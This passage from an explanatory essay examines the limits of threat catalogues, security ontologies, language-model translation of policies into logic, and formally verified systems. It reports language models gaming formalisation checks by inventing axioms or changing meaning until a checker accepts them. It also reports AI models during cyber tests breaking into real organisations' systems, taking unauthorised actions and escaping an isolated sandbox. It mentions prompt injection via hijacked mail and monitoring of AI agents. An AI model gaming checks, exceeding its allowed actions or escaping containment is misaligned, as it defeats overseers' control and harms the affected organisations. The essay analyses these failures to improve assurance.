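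In 70 percent of their assumptions, the students described a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", without saying which threats it affected. The experts did this in 58 percent of theirs. Van Landuyt and Joosen had to work out the effect from the rest of the threat model, and in 14 cases they could not. Only about 9 percent of the assumptions referred to the attacker, even indirectly.

An exclusion makes the second premise conditional. If the analyst relied on assumptions A₁ to Aₙ, the most that the analysis can support is

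A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → ∀t ( threat(t) → listed(t) )

When one of the assumptions fails, the threats it excluded become real, but they are not in the catalogue, so a coverage query would give the same reassuring answer as before. Van Landuyt and Joosen note that successful attacks often work by breaking an assumption. They give SecureDrop, which whistleblowers use to send documents to journalists, as an example of better practice, because its developers publish their threat analysis with the assumptions it depends on.

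A knowledge base can keep track of such assumptions if the analyst writes them as rules instead of deleting the threat. Suppose the assistant's operator leaves out t5, planted instructions from a colleague's hijacked mail account, because the staff's accounts are supposedly secure. The operator could write:

```
listed(t5) ← not secure(staffAccounts)
```

With negation as failure, t5 stays in the catalogue until somebody records that the accounts are secure, and it returns if they withdraw that record after a break-in. The closed-world reading errs on the safe side here. The rule can't help with assumptions that analysts make without noticing and therefore never write down.

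### Structured hazard analysis for AI systems

AI companies have published frameworks for managing serious risks. According to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), these frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of identifying hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius tried Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a systematic method that engineers use in aviation, rail and the car industry. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can occur even when every component works as designed.

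The analyst first lists the losses people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what information comes back. For each command, the analyst asks whether it could be unsafe in four ways: if it is not given, if it is given, if it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and if it lasts too long or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could come about.

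Suppose the assistant's operator can switch off the browser when something looks wrong. The operator might fail to do so during an attack, do so too late, or do so halfway through a payment and cause a double charge. The operator might also switch the browser back on before removing the planted page. A catalogue of attacks would probably contain none of these, because they are the operator's mistakes.

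Mylius applied the method to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company while monitoring software and human reviewers supervise it. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this situation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Mylius's analysis made explicit several human, organisational, operational and technical factors that the safety case would need to address to give stronger assurance.

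This is weaker evidence against workshops than it may appear, because the earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive and Mylius did not ask a second group to analyse the same system in a workshop. Mylius therefore claims only that unstructured methods may miss such factors, and accepts that other systematic methods might find them too. Mylius also cites a supporting pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects in the company's services. Doing the analysis at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

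STPA lets a reviewer see when a question has been skipped, because each command in the diagram should have an answer to each of the four questions. Nobody can tell from the minutes of a workshop which questions the participants never raised. Mylius argues that without a systematic method, nobody can be highly confident that a safety case covers every significant risk.

Even a perfectly executed analysis is exhaustive only relative to its inputs. If the diagram leaves out a person or program that can give commands, the analyst asks no questions about it. Mylius also took the example's 18 hazards from a threat model that was assumed to exist already. The second premise therefore also applies at this earlier stage, as the assumption that those 18 were all the hazards.

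### How much the published lists of AI risks overlap

Another way to look for omissions is to compare lists that different people drew up. Slattery and colleagues' repository sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into 24 subdomains, such as privacy, fraud and environmental harm. The documents cover between 1 and 20 subdomains each, with an average of 8, so every document omits at least four that appear in others. The researchers had excluded documents about a single sector or a single category of risk, so deliberate narrowness explains only part of these omissions.

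More than three quarters of the documents discuss failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7 percent include risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 percent include the welfare of AI systems. An organisation that used one published list as its catalogue of threats would therefore probably have no entry for attacks that pass from one AI agent to another, although tools such as *ATAG* already search for them.

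Combining the lists gives a better catalogue than any one of them, but the combined list has the same weakness as the STRIDE trees. Slattery and colleagues adjusted their categories until they fit the extracted risks, so the 24 subdomains cover the 74 documents by construction, and a risk that all the documents overlook has no entry. The total of 1,725 entries does not show that little is missing, because many of them overlap. The collection also keeps growing, with 31 documents suggested by experts added to the 43 from the original search. The overlap between independent lists can be used to estimate what they all miss, but such estimates need their own assumptions.

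Slattery and colleagues recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews. This is reasonable if reviewers use it to find subjects they have neglected, but checking all 24 gives them no evidence that the list is complete.

### No test for a sufficient list

In practice, an operator might not need an exhaustive list, only one that includes all the important threats, or enough of them to support a decision. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to quantify the risks of advanced AI. The paper concentrates on misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some cases in which an AI system escapes its operators' control. It concludes that there are no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient.

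Jackson and colleagues contrast advanced AI with nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system can fail. An advanced AI system has general abilities and works in open-ended settings, so its failures are much harder to list in advance. They say these failures defy the closed-world assumptions of traditional methods.

If analysts estimate total risk by adding up the risk from the scenarios on their list, and the list leaves some out, the total is too low even if every number in it is right. Jackson and colleagues therefore regard many current estimates as lower bounds. These estimates can still show which of two safeguards removes more of the known risk, but they are much less suitable for showing that a system is safe enough to release, because that requires an upper bound.

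Cybersecurity is the best-covered field because it has ATT&CK, though Jackson and colleagues consider coverage partial even there. They found no equivalent for loss of control, AI manipulation of people, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. ATT&CK draws on what real attackers have done, but loss of control has no comparable historical cases, so a catalogue would have to rely much more on experiments and experts' imagination. A program could process that catalogue just as quickly as ATT&CK, and the coverage percentages would look the same.

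### Ways in that nobody planted

Even the people who build a system may not know all the ways into it. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with fairly strong security controls. Unlike in many such exercises, the designers deliberately planted no weaknesses for the attacker to find, but two OpenAI models still compromised the network in every completed run without human help.

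The conditions favoured the attackers, as the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert staff might have stopped the attack. These caveats matter more for judging how dangerous the models are than for the second premise, since the routes were in the network whether or not anyone was watching. The setup error is itself an example of the problem, because people can't list a mistake they don't know they have made.

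An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt on the same network. A tester who had only that model might have taken its failures as evidence that there was no way in. A claim that a list of threats is exhaustive should therefore state who searched, with what tools and when, because a stronger attacker can make the list out of date even if the system stays the same.

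## Whether the formal statements say what their authors meant

An axiom can be false, or it can fail to express what its author meant. When the operator recorded counters(filter, t1), the formula expressed what the operator meant, but it was false of the real filter, which ignores attachments. Examining the assistant can expose a false axiom. If the author has the right idea but writes a formula that means something else, somebody has to compare the formula with the author's intention, which the author may have expressed only in loose English.

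### "Only" where "some" was meant

The description-logic version of the coverage rule asks for at least one installed defence:

Threat ⊓ ∃counteredBy.InstalledDefence ⊑ CoveredThreat

Suppose the operator worries that people will count products the company considered but never bought. To rule these out, the operator decides that a threat is covered if "only installed defences" counter it, and writes:

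Threat ⊓ ∀counteredBy.InstalledDefence ⊑ CoveredThreat

In everyday English, "only installed defences counter it" suggests that at least one does. The formula requires just that nothing except installed defences counters the threat, so a threat that nothing counters also satisfies it. Ławrynowicz gives the example of the class of things that eat only vegetarian products. By the same logic, a stone belongs to this class because it eats nothing.

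Whether the program reports t2 as covered depends on how it treats missing facts. Under the closed-world reading, nothing counters t2, so the program reports it as covered. An OWL reasoner derives coverage for none of the three threats, because some product that nobody recorded or installed might also counter t1, t2 or t3. The operator will probably notice that something is wrong. But if a tester then establishes and records that nothing counters t2, the reasoner concludes that t2 is covered. The mistake can also hide real coverage. If the records list a product that would counter t1 but that the company never bought, t1 no longer meets the condition, even though the mail filter is still running.

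OWL has other features that are easy to misread. An author can declare that the relation "counters" has the range Threat, which Ławrynowicz calls a range constraint. If someone then enters by mistake that the filter counters the browser, the reasoner infers that the browser is a threat, though the author might expect an error message. The reasoner finds a contradiction only if the ontology also has an axiom that nothing can be both a tool and a threat.

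### A defence that spreads from one part to the whole

Many knowledge bases have rules that carry a property from a part to the whole. Seyed, Rector and colleagues, in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, give the example that a fault in a car's battery is also a fault in the car. They add that the pattern has exceptions. Amputating a finger is an operation on the hand but not an amputation of the hand.

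An operator could easily apply the pattern to defences, with "protected" meaning protected against planted instructions:

```
partOf(mailReader, assistant)   partOf(browser, assistant)
protected(mailReader)

protected(X) ← partOf(Y, X), protected(Y)
```

The program derives protected(assistant) because the mail reader is protected and is part of the assistant, even though the browser, another part, has no defence. The same rule would be reasonable for "vulnerable", because an attacker often needs only one way in. The whole is protected only if every part that an attacker could use is protected.

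SNOMED CT, a large formal vocabulary of medical terms, shows how hard such rules are to get right. Its editors gave each body part three classes. "Heart Structure" includes the heart and all its parts, "Entire Heart" only the whole organ, and "Part of Heart" only the parts. Inflammation of the heart muscle is located in part of the heart, so a reasoner correctly classifies it as a type of heart inflammation. The reasoner does not classify it as pancarditis, inflammation throughout the heart, because pancarditis is defined with "Entire Heart". The scheme works only if editors choose the right class every time. If they define amputation of the upper limb with the "Structure" class, the reasoner infers that amputating a finger is a type of upper-limb amputation.

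In 2011, SNOMED CT placed the arteries of the foot in the abdomen and classified diabetes as a disease of the abdomen. It also failed to classify a heart attack as ischaemic heart disease, so a search for patients with that disease could miss people who had had heart attacks. Most of the known problems were systematic, because the reasoner applied the same faulty pattern to many terms. *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT* (Héja, Surján and Varga, 2008) had found that the vocabulary confused "is a kind of" with other relations, mostly "is part of".

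Later audits also found errors, though each looked at only one area of the vocabulary. In *Outlier concepts auditing methodology for a large family of biomedical ontologies*, an expert found modelling issues in 14 of 100 concepts sampled from the specimen hierarchy of the January 2018 release. *Missing lateral relationships in top-level concepts of an ontology* covers concepts for findings about eyes and vision. Experts judged that relationships were missing from 42 of 96 concepts in the group where the researchers expected the most gaps, and from 24 of 96 concepts elsewhere.

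### A check that tests nothing

Suppose the operator forbids the assistant to mail secrets to outside addresses, and writes a rule to find violations:

```
violation(M) ← sent(M), contains(M, secret),
               recipient(M, A), outside(A)
```

The mail log, however, uses the label "secrets", with a final "s". The rule never matches, so the program reports no violations, just as it would if the assistant had behaved perfectly. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes a way to translate written policies for AI agents into Datalog, warns that a wrong assumption about the recorded facts can produce a rule that never matches, without an error message.

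Logicians call a statement vacuously true if it holds only because nothing meets its condition. "Every message that contains a secret stays inside the company" is vacuously true if no message contains a secret, or if the program cannot recognise the ones that do. The mistake with "only" happened the same way, where t2 passed because there were no defences to examine.

A standard reasoner service tests whether a class can have any members. It would detect a rule about recipients who are both colleagues and outsiders, if an axiom makes the two exclusive. But it would not detect the spelling mistake, because a message labelled "secret" is possible, even though the log contains none. A better test is to add a fake message that breaks the rule and see whether the program reports it. The program could also show how many messages met each condition, so that someone who sees a zero next to "contains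 a secret" knows to check the rule.

### Security vocabularies that nobody has tested

The reviews that Lourenço and colleagues summarise give little reason to think that security vocabularies contain fewer errors than SNOMED CT. A 2008 review of 16 security ontologies found inconsistent definitions and few formal axioms. A 2015 review again criticised their formal rigour and validation. The 2020 review of fifty ontologies found that few had been explicitly validated and that their developers relied mostly on informal reviews.

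Lourenço and colleagues examined 73 papers in 25 subfields and consider the lack of formal validation the field's most pressing problem. They found the most formal reasoning in work on security audits, and none in threat and vulnerability modelling, intrusion detection or malware analysis. This comparison rests on about three papers per subfield. Lourenço and colleagues also seem to define formal reasoning narrowly, since two of the threat-modelling systems they describe use rules to infer threats or missing information. The evidence for poor validation is stronger, because several reviews independently found the same problem.

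Serious mistakes in an ontology can go unnoticed if nobody reasons over it. People noticed errors in SNOMED CT because it produced absurd conclusions about feet and abdomens, and in many cases they could trace the cause only with a reasoner's help. A threat vocabulary used only as a list of labels never produces such conclusions. Outsiders often cannot check it either, because many cybersecurity ontologies are unpublished or hard to obtain.

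### How faithfully language models translate

Language models can now translate policies and requirements into logic. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon already uses this approach in a commercial service, the automated reasoning checks in its Bedrock platform. The models' mistakes include some that are easy to overlook. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) sorts them into types such as omitted premises, invented axioms, and a "not" that applies to the wrong part of a sentence. In the worst type of invention, the model adds the desired conclusion as an axiom, so the proof succeeds whatever the premises say. An example of a misplaced "not" would be a policy that the assistant must not both hold secrets and browse the web:

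- intended: ¬( holdsSecrets ∧ browses )
- written: ¬holdsSecrets ∧ browses

The second formula requires the assistant to browse.

Some of the most careful measurements come from mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Lean can check that a translation is well formed, but not that it means the same as the original. The researchers had no official translations for comparison, so they accepted a translation if it was well formed and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of 59 outputs from another system, this test agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases.

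An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced well-formed translations of 198 statements, but only 131 passed the test for faithfulness. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 rejected translations were wrong. So at least 24 percent of the statements were translated into valid Lean that had the wrong meaning. One of these statements was that a set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets the translated conditions but lacks the identity. Another translation left the loop out of a condition about loops, so the condition was always true.

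The agent could submit drafts to Lean and revise them using its error messages. Across several versions of the agent, this raised the share of well-formed translations by 49 percentage points on average, but 22 of those points came from translations that failed the faithfulness test. A model can evidently satisfy a checker by changing the meaning of a statement. An operator who lets a model revise a policy until the reasoner accepts it runs the same risk.

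Newer models do much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed translations of 94 and 96 percent of the statements. GPT-5.2, acting as the only judge, accepted 83 percent from each model, compared with 21 percent of its own translations made without tools. Claude Opus 5.5, which had written some of the 54 rejected translations, then reviewed them with GPT-6.1 Sol, and they classified only 4 as real errors. Nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both translators may have seen the textbooks in training, so the translators' true error rate could be higher.

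As translators improve, a judge's false alarms become a larger share of its rejections. Let e be the share of well-formed translations that are wrong, f the share of good ones that the judge rejects, and m the share of wrong ones that it accepts. Zhang and colleagues calculate the share of rejections that are real errors as

e(1 − m) / ( e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f )

Suppose a judge rejects 10 percent of correct translations and accepts 10 percent of wrong ones. If 30 percent of the translations are wrong, 79 percent of its rejections are real errors, but if only 1 percent are wrong, that share falls to 8 percent. An operator who improved the translator but kept the same judge could therefore spend most of the review time on false alarms, and might start to ignore the judge.

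Other automated judges accept too many wrong translations. The developers of Herald, a system that translates mathematics from English into a formal language, had one language model translate its output back into English and another compare the result with the original. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) repeated this evaluation and reproduced the published accuracy of 97 percent, but a manual check found that only 67 percent of the translations were correct.

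Laws are closer than mathematics to an operator's policies. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 translate 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas into first-order logic. Each model then translated its formula back into English, and that English into a second formula. A solver found the two formulas logically equivalent for 45 to 67 percent of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After a model diagnosed the failures and tried to repair them, the figure rose to between 79 and 95 percent. These percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the first formula can be right even if the model makes a mistake in a later translation. The rules that still failed after repair often contained exceptions, nested conditions, or numerical limits that depended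 on something else, all of which are common in security policies.

*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) translates sections of Virginia's driving law into a temporal logic, which can express the order of events. Formulas from four language-model generators all had the same meaning for only 25 percent of the sections, compared with 87 percent of the entries in an established benchmark. Length probably explains part of the difference, since the legal sections averaged 273 words and the benchmark entries nine. NeuroSTAR finds sequences of events for which the formulas give different results, and the models use these to revise the formulas. The researchers reviewed the resulting formulas for 106 sections, and 89 met a condition that every correct translation must meet. The other 17 were therefore wrong, and some of the 89 may be too.

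Even the reference answers can be unreliable. Across four benchmarks, Saha and colleagues removed 18 sentence-formula pairs because the formula was wrong, was trivially true or false, or changed meaning in their version of the logic. Many other sentences were ambiguous. One was an instruction to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. Its reference formula permits a visit to the second place before the first, although "first" suggests otherwise. If an operator writes "first scan the file, then open it", a similarly loose formula would allow the assistant to open the file, scan it and open it again.

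### What the available checks miss

The most direct check is a set of test questions whose answers the author knows in advance, which Lourenço and colleagues recommend for security ontologies. For the assistant, the author could ask whether a threat with no defence counts as covered, and whether the assistant counts as protected if its browser is not. These questions would expose the mistakes with "only" and with the part-whole rule. But the author has to think of the right questions, and an author who has misunderstood the policy may also write the wrong answers, so it helps if someone else writes the questions and answers before seeing the formulas.

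Independent double translation requires no known answers. Two people or models translate the same policy without seeing each other's work, and a solver looks for a situation in which their formulas φ and ψ differ:

¬( φ ↔ ψ )

If the solver finds a situation in which the formulas give different results, it can present that situation as a concrete case for the author to decide. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied repeated translation to medical device requirements and found that it exposes hidden ambiguity. If no such situation exists, the formulas are equivalent, but both may be wrong in the same way. Zhang and colleagues point out that different language models make correlated errors, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it appears.

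Translating a formula back into English and then into logic again is a less independent check. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version will probably lack it too, and the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the English versions. It flagged about 16 percent of the rules whose formulas agreed, though they caution that this model is unreliable on legal text. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* hides the original policy from the model that translates the rules back, so that model can't copy the policy's wording. The paper also compares the finished policy's decisions with a language-model judge's, but the translator and the judge use the same underlying model, so a misreading they share would go unnoticed.

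Breaking an axiom on purpose shows whether a check can fail. The operator might delete the fact that the mail filter counters t1 and run the coverage query again. If t1 is still covered, something is wrong with the rule, unless another defence also counters t1. With the "only" mistake and the closed-world reading, t1 would stay covered. Deleting the rule about mailed secrets would leave the report unchanged, which would show that the rule had never matched anything. But a faulty rule can also pass this kind of test. If the operator deletes the fact that the mail reader is protected, the assistant stops counting as protected, as expected, even though the part-whole rule is wrong. The method also can't find a rule that the author forgot to write, since there is nothing to break.

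People can also read the formal version themselves, but this is difficult. In a user study reported in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025), participants reviewed changes to cloud access policies. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy was 39 percent without help and 93 percent with a tool that describes in readable form which requests a policy allows. A language model simplifies the description, and a program rejects the simplified version if it departs too far from the actual policy. Reviewers can then judge the policy by what it allows instead of by its syntax, though they still need to know which requests it should allow.

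## Whether proved guarantees hold in the deployed system

Suppose the operator's formulas mean exactly what the operator intended, and a sound reasoner has proved that no secret can leave the assistant. The result still has the form

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ → P

where P is the property and A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions behind the proof. If one of them is false of the assistant that is actually running, the proof no longer supports P, though P may still hold by luck or because of some other protection.

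The assumptions fall into four groups:

| Group | What the proof takes for granted | Example for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The proved property is the one people need | It is enough that no secret leaves by mail |
| Environment | The surroundings behave as the model describes | The sandbox has no network connection |
| Attacker | Attackers can do only what the model allows | Outsiders can send mail but cannot log in as staff |
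| Tools | The proof checker, compiler and hardware work | The compiled filter does what its source code describes |

*Granite* (2026), a method for proving what information a processor can leak, has assumptions in all four. Its proof relies on about 700 lines that specify what a subset of the processor's instructions should do and what they may leak, on models of the memory and the outside world, on a definition of what an attacker can observe, and on the software that checks the proof and converts the design into a hardware language. The proof covers the processor design itself, so reviewers can read a short specification and a few models instead of the whole design, but an error in what they read could still invalidate the guarantee.

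### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined how often such assumptions fail in practice in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol to keep the copies consistent, even if messages arrive late or a machine crashes. Such protocols are hard to program correctly.

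The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while simulating network and disk faults. They searched specifically for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. They did find 16 other bugs:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
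| Specification | 2 | The specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the build program reported success |

Most of the bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment. Chapar's protocol depended on a reliable network, but its servers sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them, so a user could see the reply to a message without seeing the message. In Verdi, a client could hide extra commands inside a single request by inserting a line break. Nine of the 11 bugs could make a server crash or hang. One of these crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. The code ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover memory use.

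IronFleet's servers discarded duplicate requests, but its specification was too weak to require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include discarding duplicates. The other specification bug, in Chapar, was a check that could never fail.

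The bugs in the verification tools were more alarming. IronFleet's build program read the first line of the prover's report, which gave the number of errors found, but not the later line that reported a crash. The package also included incompatible files that made the prover crash. With both faults present, every program passed verification, including one that asserted an obviously false statement.

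The proofs worked where they applied. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. But they offer a good explanation for the lack of protocol bugs in the verified systems. A verified part can violate its proved property only if the programmers make a mistake in the code and somebody makes a matching mistake in the specification or the verifier.

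The failures occurred at the limits of what the proofs covered, although the study's design partly explains this. The researchers excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so they would not have counted bugs there. Three prototypes are also a small sample. The practical advice still seems sound, because the connecting code is only a few hundred lines long and engineers can test it separately. The researchers' test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, had no bugs in its connecting code.

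### Later evidence from verified software

The same pattern appeared in software that AI agents had written and proved. Ten agents rebuilt zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how another AI agent attacked the result in April 2026. The author first removed the proofs so that the agent would not assume the code was correct and give up. In about 19 hours, the agent ran 105 million tests and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the code that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger either problem.

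One of the main theorems about this library is that

decompress(compress(x)) = x

for any data x smaller than a gigabyte. A program that copied its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy this too, so the theorem is useful only alongside the agents' other proofs, which cover the compression format.

Errors in specifications and proofs may be more common than the 2017 study suggests. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company the paper calls CE Labs. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in the specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant and a wrong description of multiplication that other proofs took as an axiom.

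Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that the company had written in February that nobody had found a bug in its verified code. Symbolic Software is Kobeissi's own firm, so neither side is neutral. They may also disagree less than it appears, because code can be correct even if the proof about it is worthless. Cryspen acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it has not verified all of its code, and points to documentation of which parts it has proved. Kobeissi complains that users can easily miss the boundary between verified and unverified code. Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026) adds that the tools prove statements about a translated version of the code, which can differ from the original.

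A proof that a design is correct also doesn't show that every implementation of it is correct. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a machine-checked proof, and hundreds of groups have written their own implementations. Lim, a writer at the testing company Antithesis, reported in 2026 that the company had found bugs in every implementation it had tested. The protocol assumes that a server finishes handling one message before starting the next. HashiCorp's implementation handled one type of message in parallel to save time, which could cause its servers to record different commands at the same place in their logs. Antithesis profits from showing that software needs more testing, but it has published the logs and a detailed explanation of these faults.

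A proof can be wrongly accepted because of a flaw in the proof checker or in how people use it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short, invalid proof that Lean accepted. When a program asked for a piece of text from a position far beyond the end, the result was empty according to Lean's logic, but Lean's compiled code returned the whole text. Someone who let Lean use both results could prove that an empty text was not empty, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. The flaw was not in Lean's small core checker, because the proof worked only if its author chose to trust the compiler. Lean recorded that choice as an extra axiom, which a reader would have seen by asking for the list of axioms. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

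### Attackers who do more than the model allows

A well-known proof in cryptography held only against outsiders. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity over a network. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted with his key. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted with her key. Alice sends back Bob's number, encrypted with his key. Only Bob could have read Alice's number and only Alice could have read Bob's, so each seems to have evidence of the other's identity.

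In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol in a formal logic and derived the conclusions it was meant to support. Their logic assumed that the participants were honest. In 1995 Gavin Lowe published an attack by a dishonest participant, whom we can call Mallory:

1. Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory and sends her number and name, encrypted with Mallory's key.
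2. Mallory decrypts this, encrypts it again with Bob's key and sends it to Bob, posing as Alice.
3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted with Alice's key. Mallory can't read the reply but passes it on to Alice.
4. Alice takes it for Mallory's own reply, and returns Bob's number encrypted with Mallory's key.
5. Mallory now has Bob's number and sends it to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice.

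Mallory's attack does not break the encryption. The fix is for Bob to include his name in his reply, so that Alice, who expects an answer from Mallory, rejects it. A year later Lowe showed that a program could find the attack once its model included a dishonest insider. The flawed protocol had been public for 17 years, so choosing what to search for was probably a bigger obstacle than the search itself.

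The proof for WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi networks, fell short in a slightly different way. In 2005 Changhua He and colleagues proved that its four-message handshake keeps the session key secret and confirms both sides' identities. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found an attack that contradicts neither result. A device installed the key when it received the third message. If an attacker blocked the fourth, the access point sent the third again, and many devices then reinstalled the same key and reset the counter that keeps each packet's encryption different.

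Two packets p₁ and p₂ then go out under the same stream of key bits k:

c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k and c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k, so c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂

The symbol ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. An attacker who can guess p₁, which is often a standard message, can calculate p₂ without learning the key. The 2005 model left out the installation of the key, so its attacker could gain nothing from a repeated message. This was as much a gap in the specification as in the attacker model, because the proof covered only the secrecy of the key, and people wanted their messages to be private.

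### Tests that were connected to the internet

AI companies make a similar assumption about the environment when they test a model's hacking skills. If the test network has no connection to the internet, nothing the model does there can harm a real system. The inference is valid, but its premise was false in four cases described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during such tests. The prompts described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environments to the internet. As is standard in these tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released versions have.

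The company's list of affected tests was incomplete at first. It searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it discovered another group of tests with internet access and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The false assumption does not fully explain what happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blames the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. It mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. A false assumption of isolation cannot explain that incident. The testers had presumably relied on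 the model to stay within its task.

An environment assumption can also be true at the start of a test and become false because of what the model does. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts that OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For a capable enough model, the assumption that the sandbox is closed is therefore partly an assumption about the model itself. Checking the network settings before the test gives evidence only that the sandbox was closed at that time.

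### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to an AI system's effects on the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
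- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it does not.

One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification forbids sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecules cause disease.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide comparable assurance, because testers can always miss a failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Another advantage of the proposal is that outsiders can inspect and dispute its assumptions. However, its requirements are hard to meet. By the paper's definition, the world model should include all potential future effects that matter to the specification, which raises the same problem as requiring an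 exhaustive list of threats.

Andrew Dickson objects that any such guarantee covers only a simplified model of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from within the group behind the proposal, quotes his example of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. The reply proposes cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help, though buyers would have to trust the hardware's makers.

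Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing program, makes a related criticism in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality closely enough, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong. Hatfield-Dodds also says that neural networks contain billions of numbers, far too many for verification tools to handle, and that biologists do not know enough to prove that an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless.

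The objection about neural networks has less force against this proposal than against attempts to verify the network itself, because the network can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it. The objection about the world model is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But an attacker needs to understand only one route to harm, while the proof must cover every route, and an AI's knowledge may not be in a form that people can check.

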